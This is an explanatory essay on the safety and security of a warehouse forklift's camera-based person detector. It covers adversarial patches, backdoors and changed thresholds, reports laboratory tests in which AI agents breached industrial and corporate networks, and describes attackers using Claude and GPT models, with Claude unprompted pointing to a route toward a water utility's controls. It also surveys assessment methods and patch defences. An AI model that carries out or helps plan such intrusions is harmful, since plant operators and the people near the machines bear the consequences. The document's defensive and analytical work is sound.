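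Ordinary sabotage makes the sceptics' case stronger still. A person who can enter the warehouse and wants to hurt someone can damage a brake, loosen a rack or drive a manual forklift at them. These methods don't depend on lighting, viewing angle or the make of the detector, so an adversarial patch seems to be a worse choice for an attacker with physical access.

However, not all of this applies to every attack on a perception model. The criticism of invisible changes doesn't apply to posters and camouflage clothing, which anyone can see. The phishing comparison is also imperfect, because a criminal can send out thousands of pages and keep the ones that get through, while someone testing a pattern on a real forklift gets few attempts and may be seen. That could make it more useful to calculate the pattern on a substitute model, or it could deter the attacker.

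### What a manipulated detector offers that a cut brake line doesn't

An attacker may be able to manipulate a detector remotely and repeatedly. Loosening a rack affects one place, but a malicious update can change every truck in a fleet, and the attacker can be in another country. This applies only to attacks on the software, settings and training data, since someone still has to carry a printed pattern into the building. PYMNTS notes that factory robots with AI bring their own cameras, sensors, wireless links and update channels, each of which is a way in for an attacker.

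Manipulating a perception model may also be easier to deny than other kinds of sabotage. A cut brake line is obviously deliberate, while a missed person looks like an ordinary detector error. A backdoor can pass for a gap in the training data, but investigators can find a poster on the wall, and a changed threshold may appear in a log. Because some attacks could pass for accidents, a lack of confirmed cases would be only weak reassurance, but it would not be evidence that attacks are happening.

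Part of the sceptics' argument is that real attackers choose easy methods. By the same reasoning, a method that becomes easier should attract more of them. Researchers have published code for some patch attacks, including the 2019 attack by Thys and colleagues, so an imitator can skip much of the work. The larger change is in network intrusion, where AI can now do work that used to take specialists.

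### How AI changes the skill an intruder needs

On 6 October 2026, the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of laboratory tests in which AI models attacked operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control machinery. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated test site in Virginia that imitated a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. The operators told the models which parts of the network to examine but gave them no source code or engineering documents.

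The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a gateway that already had authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. It first edited the wrong version of the operators' display and, when that had no effect, found the right one.

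The robot-arm test is the closest to the forklift case. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), an AI agent found the arm's programming interface, obtained administrator rights, mapped its protection zones and movement limits, and carried out a controlled movement. An intruder who wanted to shorten the forklift's monitored zone would have to find much the same information. But none of the accounts describes an attempt to change those zones or to make a machine fail to detect a person, so the test shows that an agent can gain access to a robot, not that it can defeat a safety function.

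The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. Help Net Security emphasises the time saved, since a single run combined work that previously took several specialists days. Firewalls and separated networks slowed the models or blocked some actions, and a local control setting prevented a remote motor start in one run.

There are good reasons for caution about these results. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that humans approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. Booz Allen also chose the objectives and the environment and did not name the models, and no one has independently replicated the results. According to InfoCom, the company calls its findings preliminary, and the consequences in a real plant would depend partly on the plant's mechanical safeguards. Booz Allen also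 has a commercial interest, since it sells industrial security services, as advertised in its *OT Cybersecurity for Business*.

Booz Allen's separate September study, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), tested whether AI models could break into an office-type network. Of the 18 models, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion without supporting software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The company claims that the cost, time and expertise needed for advanced attacks are collapsing, and it launched a defensive product alongside the study, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*.

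The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, has since reported a similar result. It built a hardened imitation of a company network without planting a route for attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, far less than a human specialist would charge for two days' work.

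But the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the intrusion. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network contained no industrial machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against water and power systems, and Yeni Şafak reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. For the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the rate was 36.2%. This gap matters because an attacker who uses a commercial model has to get past its provider's safeguards. Frenos gave the models information about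 their targets, and the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have.

AI can shorten the same work for defenders. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, used an AI system that took three hours to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant. Most systems would typically have taken weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, which describes the partnership behind this work, acknowledges that better models could also increase the number of attackers able to pursue such targets.

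Attackers have already used AI to try to reach industrial controls. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes the security company Dragos's analysis of an intrusion into Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in the Monterrey area. The attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and Claude, without being told, identified one system as a possible path to the water controls. The attackers tried to get into that system and failed. Dragos found no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment, only much faster use of known ones.

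### What the incident figures imply for one warehouse

Cyberattacks with physical consequences are still rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide for 2025, according to TechTarget, down from 76 for 2024 in its previous report. But in October 2026, Help Net Security reported that attackers had disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states over the previous six months, causing pressure loss and flooding, and had disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. Dragos also reports that several groups that used to limit themselves to reconnaissance once inside a network now study how to disrupt physical processes.

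A rough calculation puts the count in proportion. If there are a million industrial sites in the world (an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic), 57 attacks a year amount to

57 / (1,000,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ per site per hour

PL d permits between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, roughly 15 to 150 times the rate of publicly known attacks. The real attack rate is certainly higher, because the count includes only attacks that became public. An average over a million sites is also a poor guide to the risk at the few that somebody has a reason to target, and past figures can't reflect tools that became available only this year.

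The count also excludes staff who loosen the detector's settings for convenience, such as a shift leader with the service password. If this had happened at one warehouse in a hundred, it would have affected 10,000 of the million sites, compared with 57 attacks. HVBG estimated the comparable rate for metalworking machines at 37 in a hundred.

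## Why do good functional test results not settle security, and should one assessment cover both?

Suppose the forklift's detector does very well in functional tests, which measure its performance under intended conditions with nobody trying to make it fail. The manufacturer might take this as evidence that the truck is also hard to attack. That inference fails for a simple reason:

1. A functional test measures how often the detector fails over the conditions that its testers expect.
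2. An attacker chooses the conditions.
3. Therefore, the measured failure rate sets no upper limit on the failure rate under attack.

The conclusion follows because an average says very little about rare cases. Let q(c) be the share of test encounters that took place under condition c (a particular pose, garment, distance and light), and let m(c) be the detector's miss rate under that condition. The measured miss rate is the average

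M = Σ q(c) m(c)

No term in this sum can be larger than the total, so m(c) is at most M/q(c). If M is 1%, the miss rate for a condition that made up half of the test can't exceed 2%. For a condition that made up one encounter in a million, the limit is 10,000, which rules nothing out because a miss rate never exceeds 1. If nobody wore a certain patterned jacket during the test, M contains no information about the miss rate for people wearing it.

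Engineers normally assume that similar conditions give similar results, so they treat a test with one red jacket as covering other red jackets. This assumption works reasonably well for accidents but not for adversarial examples, where a change no larger than ordinary sensor noise can turn a detection into a miss.

None of this shows that the detector is easy to fool. It shows that nobody can tell from a functional test whether it is.

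### Five frames on the forklift

Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of frames, and the truck stops as soon as it detects someone. It has five frames, or half a second, in which to do so. If misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

With ten people an hour in the truck's path, that is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, a thousand times below the PL d ceiling of 10⁻⁶. Now suppose somebody wears an adversarial patch that raises the miss rate to 70%. The probability becomes

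0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

This is more than a billion times higher, although the functional test result hasn't changed. If the patch works either in all five frames or in none, the probability is 70%.

Natural misses are also correlated, so the figure of 10⁻¹⁰ was never realistic. Suppose one encounter in 200 is with someone who is carrying a large box, and the detector misses such people in 90% of frames. If it misses everybody else in 0.55% of frames, the average is still about 1%. The probability of five misses in a row is now

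0.005 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.003

or about 30 million times the original estimate. An attacker who knows about this weakness can simply carry a box, which gives a 59% chance of five misses without any patch. The miss rate for people with boxes is the same as before, but the attacker has raised their share of encounters from 0.5% to 100%.

Attacks would have to be extremely rare not to matter. Let a be the share of encounters in which somebody uses the patch. These encounters add 10 × a × 0.17 dangerous failures per hour, so keeping that below 10⁻⁶ requires a to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁷, or one encounter in 1.7 million. That is about one in 19 years of continuous operation. An employee who wore the patch for a single shift would cause far more such encounters than this limit allows over the truck's lifetime. Perhaps nobody will ever do this, but testing the detector cannot show that, because it depends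 on how people behave.

### What failure-free hours can show

Instead of calculating with frames, a manufacturer could use field experience, such as a fleet's years of operation without a dangerous failure, to estimate how low the failure rate must be.

Assume that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour and independently of one another. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so

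T ≈ 3/λ

By the statistical rule of three, the fleet needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to support a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, the fleet would have less than a 5% chance of getting that far without a failure. For 99% confidence, it needs 4.6 million hours. A hundred trucks running day and night would take 3.4 years to reach 3 million hours. A single dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement for 95% confidence to about 4.7 million hours.

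An annex to IEC 61508 uses this kind of reasoning for software that already exists. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the annex is informative, so following it is optional, and that the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* discusses a more extreme case, the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion failure-free hours.

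A large fleet can log enough operating hours to demonstrate PL d, but the result applies only to the conditions the fleet has encountered. An hour in an empty aisle adds to the total without testing the detector. If the detector misses someone who steps aside in time, the miss may never be recorded. New weights create a different detector, so the count of hours should restart from zero.

If nobody attacked the fleet during the 3 million hours, the sample contains no encounters under attack, and the rule can't be used to draw conclusions about them. Even a record of failed attacks would be weak evidence of security because attackers, unlike dust and low sun, can change their method after a failure.

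### Separate assessments that inform each other

Good functional test results don't show that a model will withstand attacks, so someone also has to assess its security. Experts disagree about whether this should be a separate assessment.

Malm, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*, asked whether makers of mobile machines should merge the two. The researchers, from the Finnish research centre VTT and Tampere University, concluded that it is usually more practical to keep the assessments separate and cooperate at certain steps, mainly because the two have different objectives. Safety work aims to prevent accidents, while cybersecurity aims to prevent attacks or limit their effects. The risks are also hard to compare, because a permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour relates to random faults. Engineers can measure how often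 a relay wears out, but an attack depends on the system's weaknesses and the attacker's resources, knowledge and motivation, which the researchers don't regard as random. On this view, engineers can't measure the share a in the calculation above.

The IEC 62443 security standards grade protection by the attacker it should withstand. Security level (SL) 1 covers casual or accidental violations. SL 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, generic skills and low motivation. SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial control systems, and SL 4 covers those with the same means and knowledge but extensive resources and high motivation. Malm and colleagues stress that these levels have no direct correlation with SIL or PL. For example, a forklift whose stop function reaches PL d could still have a default password on its service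 port.

The two assessments also follow different schedules. A manufacturer normally repeats the safety assessment when the machine changes or an accident reveals a new risk. The security assessment also needs repeating when the attackers change, even if the machine stays the same. People who can judge a brake circuit often cannot judge a firewall. Malm and colleagues worry that a merged analysis would spend too much effort on unlikely events.

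They still want the safety and security teams to work together when identifying risks and choosing countermeasures. Otherwise, the security team may not know that the confidence threshold can determine whether someone is run over.

Their evidence comes from comparing standards, reviewing literature and talking to companies, which said they kept the assessments separate but might combine them in the future. They did not run both approaches on the same machine and count the risks each one found. They also list conditions that could make a simultaneous assessment worthwhile, such as a shared system, stakeholders, timing and aim of preventing accidents. The forklift's detector meets most of these conditions while the manufacturer is designing it, so by their own criteria it is a good candidate for closer integration than they generally recommend.

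### Why some want to keep "AI safety" and "AI security" apart

A similar debate exists about AI in general. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks. They argue that mixing up the terms leads people to choose the wrong tools, and give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental changes. But an attacker can alter the message and calculate a matching checksum, so protecting against attackers requires a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key.

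For example, a 32-bit checksum on the forklift's settings file misses random corruption about once in 4 billion cases (2³²). But if an attacker raises the confidence threshold and recalculates the checksum, the change goes unnoticed every time. Like the detector's five-frame figure, the one-in-4-billion figure applies only to accidents.

Lin and colleagues also expect clearer terms to help with funding and regulation. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works in AI governance, adds that regulators tend to treat safety and security as one thing and may regard adversarial testing as purely a security matter when its purpose is to prevent injuries. The lawyer acknowledges that a strict distinction could create organisational silos.

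The distinction helps in choosing tools, but it is a poor way to decide who is responsible for the outcome. If a detector misses a pedestrian because of a printed pattern, Lin and colleagues would call the cause a security failure, but they accept that such a failure can directly cause a safety failure, and the pedestrian needs protection either way. Intent is also hard to classify in ordinary cases. A shift leader who raises the detector's threshold to avoid needless stops acts deliberately but doesn't want to hurt anyone. If the safety team treats this as tampering and the security team treats it as a training problem, neither may deal with it.

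### One case for safety and security

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) take the opposite position in *Security-Informed Safety*, subtitled "If it's not secure, it's not safe". They start from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and arguments connecting the two. The nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries already use safety cases.

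They argue that security changes how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident, because the assessor can no longer assume a "benevolent threat model". The hazards themselves stay the same, since a truck that hits a pedestrian is the same hazard whatever the cause. They went through the outline of a safety case for a simple device, such as a smart sensor, and asked whether each claim would hold in a malicious environment. The table applies several of their claims to the forklift.

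| Claim | What suffices against accidents | What an attacker adds |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered detector is equivalent to the tested one | Matching version numbers | Proof that nobody replaced the weights on the way |
| The configuration is correct | A check of the threshold and monitored zone at installation | Control over who can change them, and independent checks |
| The truck will stay safe | Plans for worn parts and changes in the warehouse | Plans for new attacks and for protection that weakens as attackers improve |
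| The developers have found and dealt with weaknesses | Error analysis and tests | Evidence that nobody has tampered with the analysis tools |
| The system doesn't leak information that helps an attacker | Usually no such claim | Protection of the weights, passwords and design documents |

The claim that the delivered detector is equivalent to the tested one is easy to overlook because its wording doesn't change. All the functional test results come from the detector that the manufacturer tested, so if someone swapped the weights before delivery, those results are for a different product.

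Bloomfield and colleagues also outline an eight-step risk assessment for systems that already have a safety case. It starts with the system and its surroundings, adds possible attackers and attack scenarios, and then concentrates on the attacks with the worst consequences and what differs from the existing analysis. For the forklift, the team could reuse the analysis of the brake and focus on the threshold, the weights and the aisle.

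The weakness of this approach is that somebody still has to decide when the risk is low enough. British safety law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and Bloomfield and colleagues expected that showing this for security risks would be problematic. Their example is also an outline rather than a case for a real product, so it shows where security fits in the argument but not whether joint cases prevent more accidents.

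Their view has since gained official support in the UK. *Security-informed safety*, a guidance page from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it doesn't consider the impact of security. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional body, gives a framework for a combined argument. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, the group that wrote the framework was still working on how to evaluate risks at the intersection of the two fields. Malm and colleagues want to keep that step separate.

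The two positions are closer than they appear. Malm and colleagues accept a common summary of both analyses, and the case for a joint assessment does not require converting an attacker's motivation into failures per hour. For the forklift, it seems sensible to keep the estimates separate but use them in a single argument. The safety team would give a rate for random failures, the security team would state which attackers the truck can withstand, and one person would sign the claim that it will stop for people. Two separate reports could each be correct and still omit the poster in the aisle, because the safety team would consider it an attack and the security team would see no intrusion.

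### Keeping machine learning out of the decisive function

Others would avoid the problem by not letting a learned model make the decisive safety decision. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, for example, accepted a driverless vehicle whose route depended on machine learning, but not one whose speed depended on it.

Their objection is about the difficulty of assessing learned models in general, but attackers make it stronger. If a conventional scanner stops the forklift for any object, regardless of what the camera reports, the assessor no longer needs to know how often a printed pattern can hide a person, a number nobody knows how to obtain.

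However, it doesn't remove the need for a security assessment. According to University of York guidance on an automated vehicle, parts without machine learning are also open to attack. False data sent to the software that sets the target speed could make the vehicle crash into obstacles that its lidar had correctly detected. The TRITON attackers targeted conventional safety controllers, and someone with the forklift's service password could shorten the scanner's monitored zone.

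The drawback is more needless stops, which also give staff more reason to interfere with the device. This position is still the easiest to defend for the forklift today, provided the warehouse can tolerate the extra stops.

### Where safety and security measures get in each other's way

Whichever approach a manufacturer chooses, some measures that improve safety weaken security, and vice versa. The UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) warns that unmanaged conflicts of this kind can introduce additional safety and security failure modes.

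Security engineers want to fix a known vulnerability within days. But Malm and colleagues explain that engineers in industrial control must test software changes thoroughly and introduce them step by step, often during planned shutdowns. The equipment also typically stays in use for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office systems.

The conflict is worse with a learned detector. Suppose a pattern that hides people from the detector appears on the internet, and the manufacturer retrains the detector to recognise people who wear it. The new weights may handle crouching workers differently, so the old test results no longer apply. If the approval was based on 3 million failure-free hours, a hundred trucks would need 3.4 years to collect them again. In the meantime, the manufacturer has to either keep the detector that the pattern fools or use one whose miss rate is unknown. It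 could limit the trucks to walking pace during that time, but only if somebody has planned for this and the warehouse accepts the slower work.

Locking users out after several wrong passwords keeps intruders from guessing their way in. If the same lock also blocks a forklift's remote emergency stop, it can prevent someone from saving a colleague. Malm and colleagues therefore insist that denying access must never affect safety and the emergency stop must always be available. Stopping may not be enough, either. If the forklift has pinned someone against a rack, a rescuer needs to reverse it at once, possibly without a password. A slow reverse mode that anyone can use would solve this, but it would also give every visitor some control over the forklift.

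**Attackers can exploit safe stops.** In functional safety, the response to almost any doubt is to stop the machine. Malm and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows what triggers a stop can use it to shut down the warehouse. Stopping can also be dangerous. The York guidance gives the example of a vehicle that brakes in the middle of a road junction. A forklift that brakes hard could drop a raised load.

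Security measures can add to these stops. Suppose a program checks every frame for signs of manipulation and halts the truck when it finds any. At ten frames a second, even a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 frames means about three needless stops in an eight-hour shift. An attacker who learns what triggers the program can cause as many more as they like.

Encrypting the stop command would hide it from an eavesdropper, who gains little by reading it, but could also delay the command or make faults harder to observe. Malm and colleagues recommend protecting control signals with cryptographic checks that reveal tampering but leave the content readable. They recommend reserving encryption for configuration data, such as passwords and settings, where a short delay does no harm.

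**Warnings and secrecy.** Workers have a right to know about the machine's dangers, but security engineers prefer to keep weaknesses confidential. If the manual warns that the detector often misses people who carry large boxes, workers can keep their distance, but an attacker also learns how to avoid detection. In this case the manual should include the warning, because people carrying boxes are far more common than attackers. Malm and colleagues similarly write that security measures may not violate safety requirements.

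### One hazard, analysed jointly

A fault tree traces a hazard, such as the forklift continuing to drive towards a person in its path, back to its possible causes. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. Both use OR where any one branch is enough and AND where all are necessary, so an analyst can attach an attack tree to a fault tree wherever a cause could be deliberate.

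The truck fails to stop if any of these happens:

- The detector doesn't report the person.
  - An ordinary miss, for instance because of a box
  - A printed pattern, a false signal at the sensor or a backdoor
- The software discards or ignores the report.
  - A programming error
  - A raised threshold or a shortened zone
- The brake doesn't act.
  - Wear or a broken cable
  - Sabotage or a blocked stop command

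The raised threshold has its own attack tree. The attacker must reach the service port or the site network, log in, and avoid discovery at the morning check. To log in, the attacker needs a stolen password, a shared one, or the manufacturer's default. Changing the default password removes only the last option.

An analyst can add up the estimated rates of the accidental causes. The deliberate causes have no such rates, but the analyst can still use the tree by assuming that an attack has succeeded and checking what else would have to go wrong for the hazard to occur. In this tree nothing else would, because the main branches are joined by OR. Adding an independent scanner puts an AND gate above the tree, so the hazard then requires both the camera system and the scanner to fail.

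That AND holds only if no single attack can defeat both the camera and the scanner. In a tree of accidental causes, the two would count as independent, because wear in one doesn't cause wear in the other. But if one service password opens the settings of both, an attacker who steals it can defeat both. Bloomfield and colleagues expect security to challenge the independence of safety barriers in this way, and an analyst can see the problem only when accidental causes and attacks are in the same tree.

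Malm and colleagues also find it easier to combine safety and security in such top-down trees than in component-by-component lists. But they suggest starting with separate, systematic analyses of each and merging the results if needed, because a tree contains only the causes its makers thought of.

STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), which Young and Leveson introduced in 2013, is a method that looks at commands instead of broken parts. The analyst draws who controls what and which feedback they receive, then asks how each command could be unsafe. For the forklift's stop command, there are four possibilities:

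| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| No stop when one is necessary | A person behind a box | A raised threshold |
| A stop when none is necessary | A shadow | False echoes |
| The stop comes too late | An overloaded processor | Flashing lights that slow the software down |
| The stop ends too soon | A person crouches in front of the halted truck | A pattern hides a person from the halted truck |

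The last row is easy to overlook in a fault tree that begins with a moving truck. Suppose the forklift restarts after ten consecutive frames in which it detects no person. The patch from the earlier example causes misses in 70% of frames, so if misses are independent, any given ten frames all look empty only 2.8% of the time. But the halted truck keeps taking ten pictures a second, so ten misses in a row occur after about 115 frames on average, or 11.5 seconds. The truck then drives at someone it had already detected. Requiring a person to press a restart button would prevent this but would make interruptions longer.

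Malm and colleagues caution that STPA-Sec alone can't guarantee a full security analysis, because it doesn't examine external threats. They describe combining it with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six threat types: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the restart, an assessor using the checklist might ask whether somebody could change the number of empty frames from ten to two, and whether a log would record who did it.

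Road-vehicle engineers have tried a joint safety and security procedure on perception models. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) start with a shared description of the system, then make a safety table and a security table for the same weaknesses. In the safety table they rate how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and whether a driver can still intervene. In the security table they rate the impact and how feasible the attack is.

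The researchers rate the risk from a misleading sticker as high, although the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They also rate poisoned training data as a high risk because they think it is easy to insert, but that could be wrong for a forklift manufacturer that takes its own training pictures. All the ratings are their own judgements, so another manufacturer can adopt their procedure but not their results.

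IEC TR 63069 (2019), a technical report on combining functional safety and security in industrial automation, gives general principles but no method of analysis. Under these principles, security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and neither should interfere with the other. The report also lets safety assessors assume that the security measures are effective, which keeps the safety and security assessments manageable.

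For the forklift's settings and updates, this assumption is reasonable if somebody has checked the passwords, signatures and network. It fails for the poster in the aisle, which needs no password and crosses no network boundary, so even a network at SL 4 wouldn't stop it. Someone has to write down who is responsible for objects in the camera's view. BSI (2025) has published a guide to the assumptions people make when they combine functional safety and cybersecurity, with indicators they can measure and test. It would be useful to add "Nobody will place a misleading pattern where the truck can see it" to the forklift's list, because people would find it hard to sign off on that assumption once it was written down.

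## Which protective measures hold up against an attacker?

Nobody can rule out a misleading pattern in the aisle, so the forklift has to stay safe when one appears. Its manufacturer can make the detector harder to fool, design the forklift so that it injures nobody when the detector is fooled, and keep attackers away from the software. Most published research is about the detector, and many of the proposed defences failed once somebody attacked them properly.

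### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimises it on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce:

minimise E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)] over θ

The maximum is over every change δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training pictures. In practice, the training software computes an attack against the current parameters, adjusts the parameters so that the attack works less well, and repeats with a new attack.

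The four-pixel classifier missed the person because the attack lowered its score of 0.4 by 0.6, a drop that grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training would push the weights towards values that give people a higher score relative to that sum. This favours a few strong clues over many weak ones.

How well adversarial training works depends on the attacks used in it. The Lamarr Institute's *Priority for safe Machine Learning* describes a small demonstration on traffic signs in which training with examples from one attack program stopped a different attack that had worked before, but it claims protection only "to a certain extent".

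Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, report one of the strongest recent results for person detectors. During training, they placed patches at random positions on the objects, divided each patch into 64 squares and kept the half where the gradient was largest. They also changed every pixel in the picture by up to 4/255. This training raised the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 37.3% to 77.6% on photographs of pedestrians carrying the patch that Thys and colleagues published in 2019. Without an attack, it lowered average precision only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%. On computer-generated people in adversarial clothing, average precision rose from 0.2% to 60.2% for one kind of clothing and from 0.3% to 56.4% for another.

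Training on patches alone did not help, leaving average precision at 35.4% against the 2019 patch and below 2% against the clothing. Much of the improvement came from the faint changes across the whole picture, apparently because they kept the detector from adapting only to small patches. The benefit also varies with the detector. A transformer-based detector reached only 16.8% average precision against one of the two kinds of clothing. Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO detector.

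Using each gradient calculation for both the attack and the parameter update kept the computation needed close to that of ordinary training, and the truck's computer does no extra work afterwards. Adversarial training is therefore easy to recommend, but it offers no guarantee, and at an average precision of 60% the detector still misses many people.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Other defences try to find the patch itself. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) added a "patch" class to a detector, so that it detects the pattern as well as the person carrying it. This takes almost no extra computing. Others use a separate network to outline the patch and black it out, or a generative model to find regions that don't resemble ordinary pictures. *DisPatch* (2025) uses an image generator to neutralise patches, and reports that they no longer fool the detector, though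 they may remain visible.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences on person detection in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They made 94 kinds of patches and 94,000 test images. Without a defence, average precision was 30.74%, averaged over eleven detectors. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%.

These three differ more in computing time than in accuracy. NutNet took roughly 70 milliseconds per picture, which would just fit between two of the forklift's frames if the forklift's computer were as fast as the researchers'. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, during which the forklift would travel 60 metres.

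Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 kinds of patches at distances of up to 9 metres. Most defences that had done well on digital pictures still worked on these photographs. PAD did worse than many others because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. On the forklift, that error would be dangerous even without an attacker. The defences were weakest when the camera faced the patch within 30 degrees of straight ahead, which is roughly how the forklift would approach it.

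Natural-looking patches, such as those resembling a dog, are weaker attacks but harder to detect, and most defences did little better against them than no defence. More varied training data helps. After retraining on the new collection, the defence SAC raised average precision from 4.17% to 71.29% against a kind of patch absent from the training data. Ad-YOLO, the defence by Ji and colleagues, improved only from 18.29% to 22.36% on the same patch.

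*Machine Beats Machine* (Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues, 2022) also tested a way to recognise manipulated images, in one of the few experiments with pictures from a real factory. The team used 1,194 pictures of a decorative shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands and altered some of them with projected gradient descent. They then measured how similar each picture was to a plain white one and grouped the results with a clustering program, which separated altered from unaltered pictures with at most one error.

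This evidence is weaker than it seems. The alterations were visible to the naked eye, nobody tried to evade the check, and the factory's system inspects product quality rather than protecting people. Two models trained with the correct labels could barely tell the groups apart, yet clustering without labels did so almost perfectly. This is odd and may point to a mistake in the experiment. In any case, an attacker who can alter pictures digitally already has access to the data stream, and securing that stream is a more direct remedy.

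### Why so many defences failed

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to overcome it. If the defence removes high-contrast patches, the attacker adds a contrast penalty to the optimisation and looks for a smooth patch that still hides a person. Zheng and colleagues bypassed one of the older defences in this way.

Some defences appear to work only because they make the gradient useless. Suppose the four-pixel classifier rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an automatic attack fails. But the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, which gives the same altered picture as before, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4). Rounding doesn't change these values, so the classifier misses the person again. If a defence makes random changes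 instead, the attacker can average over many of them, as patch designers do with lighting and angle.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences, even though their inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

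Defences for person detectors have also looked strong until they were tested with adaptive attacks. Ji and colleagues reported an average precision of 80.31% for their defended detector under a white-box attack, compared with 33.93% for the unprotected one. They made new patches against the defended detector but used the 2019 method unchanged. When Li and colleagues tested the defence with adaptive attacks, it reached 39.0%, barely above the 37.3% of their unprotected detector. The two tests used different detectors, which may explain part of the gap.

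*Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposed putting a fixed, specially optimised border around every picture to counteract patches. In the later test, average precision under attack was 19.3% with this border, lower than with no defence. The border also lowered average precision without an attack from 96.2% to 69.1%. None of the ten defences in this test that work without adversarial training achieved an average precision above 6% against adversarial clothing.

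Some defences hold up better. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD withstood their adaptive attack, and they attribute this to the complexity of the large model inside it. That is a poor reason for confidence, because someone may later find a better way to calculate the gradient. They also found two defences that target properties a patch seems to need, so a patch without them fools the detector less. This is a better reason for confidence, but these two defences were among the weaker ones against ordinary patches.

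### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Randomised smoothing gives such a guarantee against faint changes to a whole picture. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. A small deliberate change mostly disappears in the noise, so it can shift the vote only by a limited amount. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning answer has at least a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

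R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

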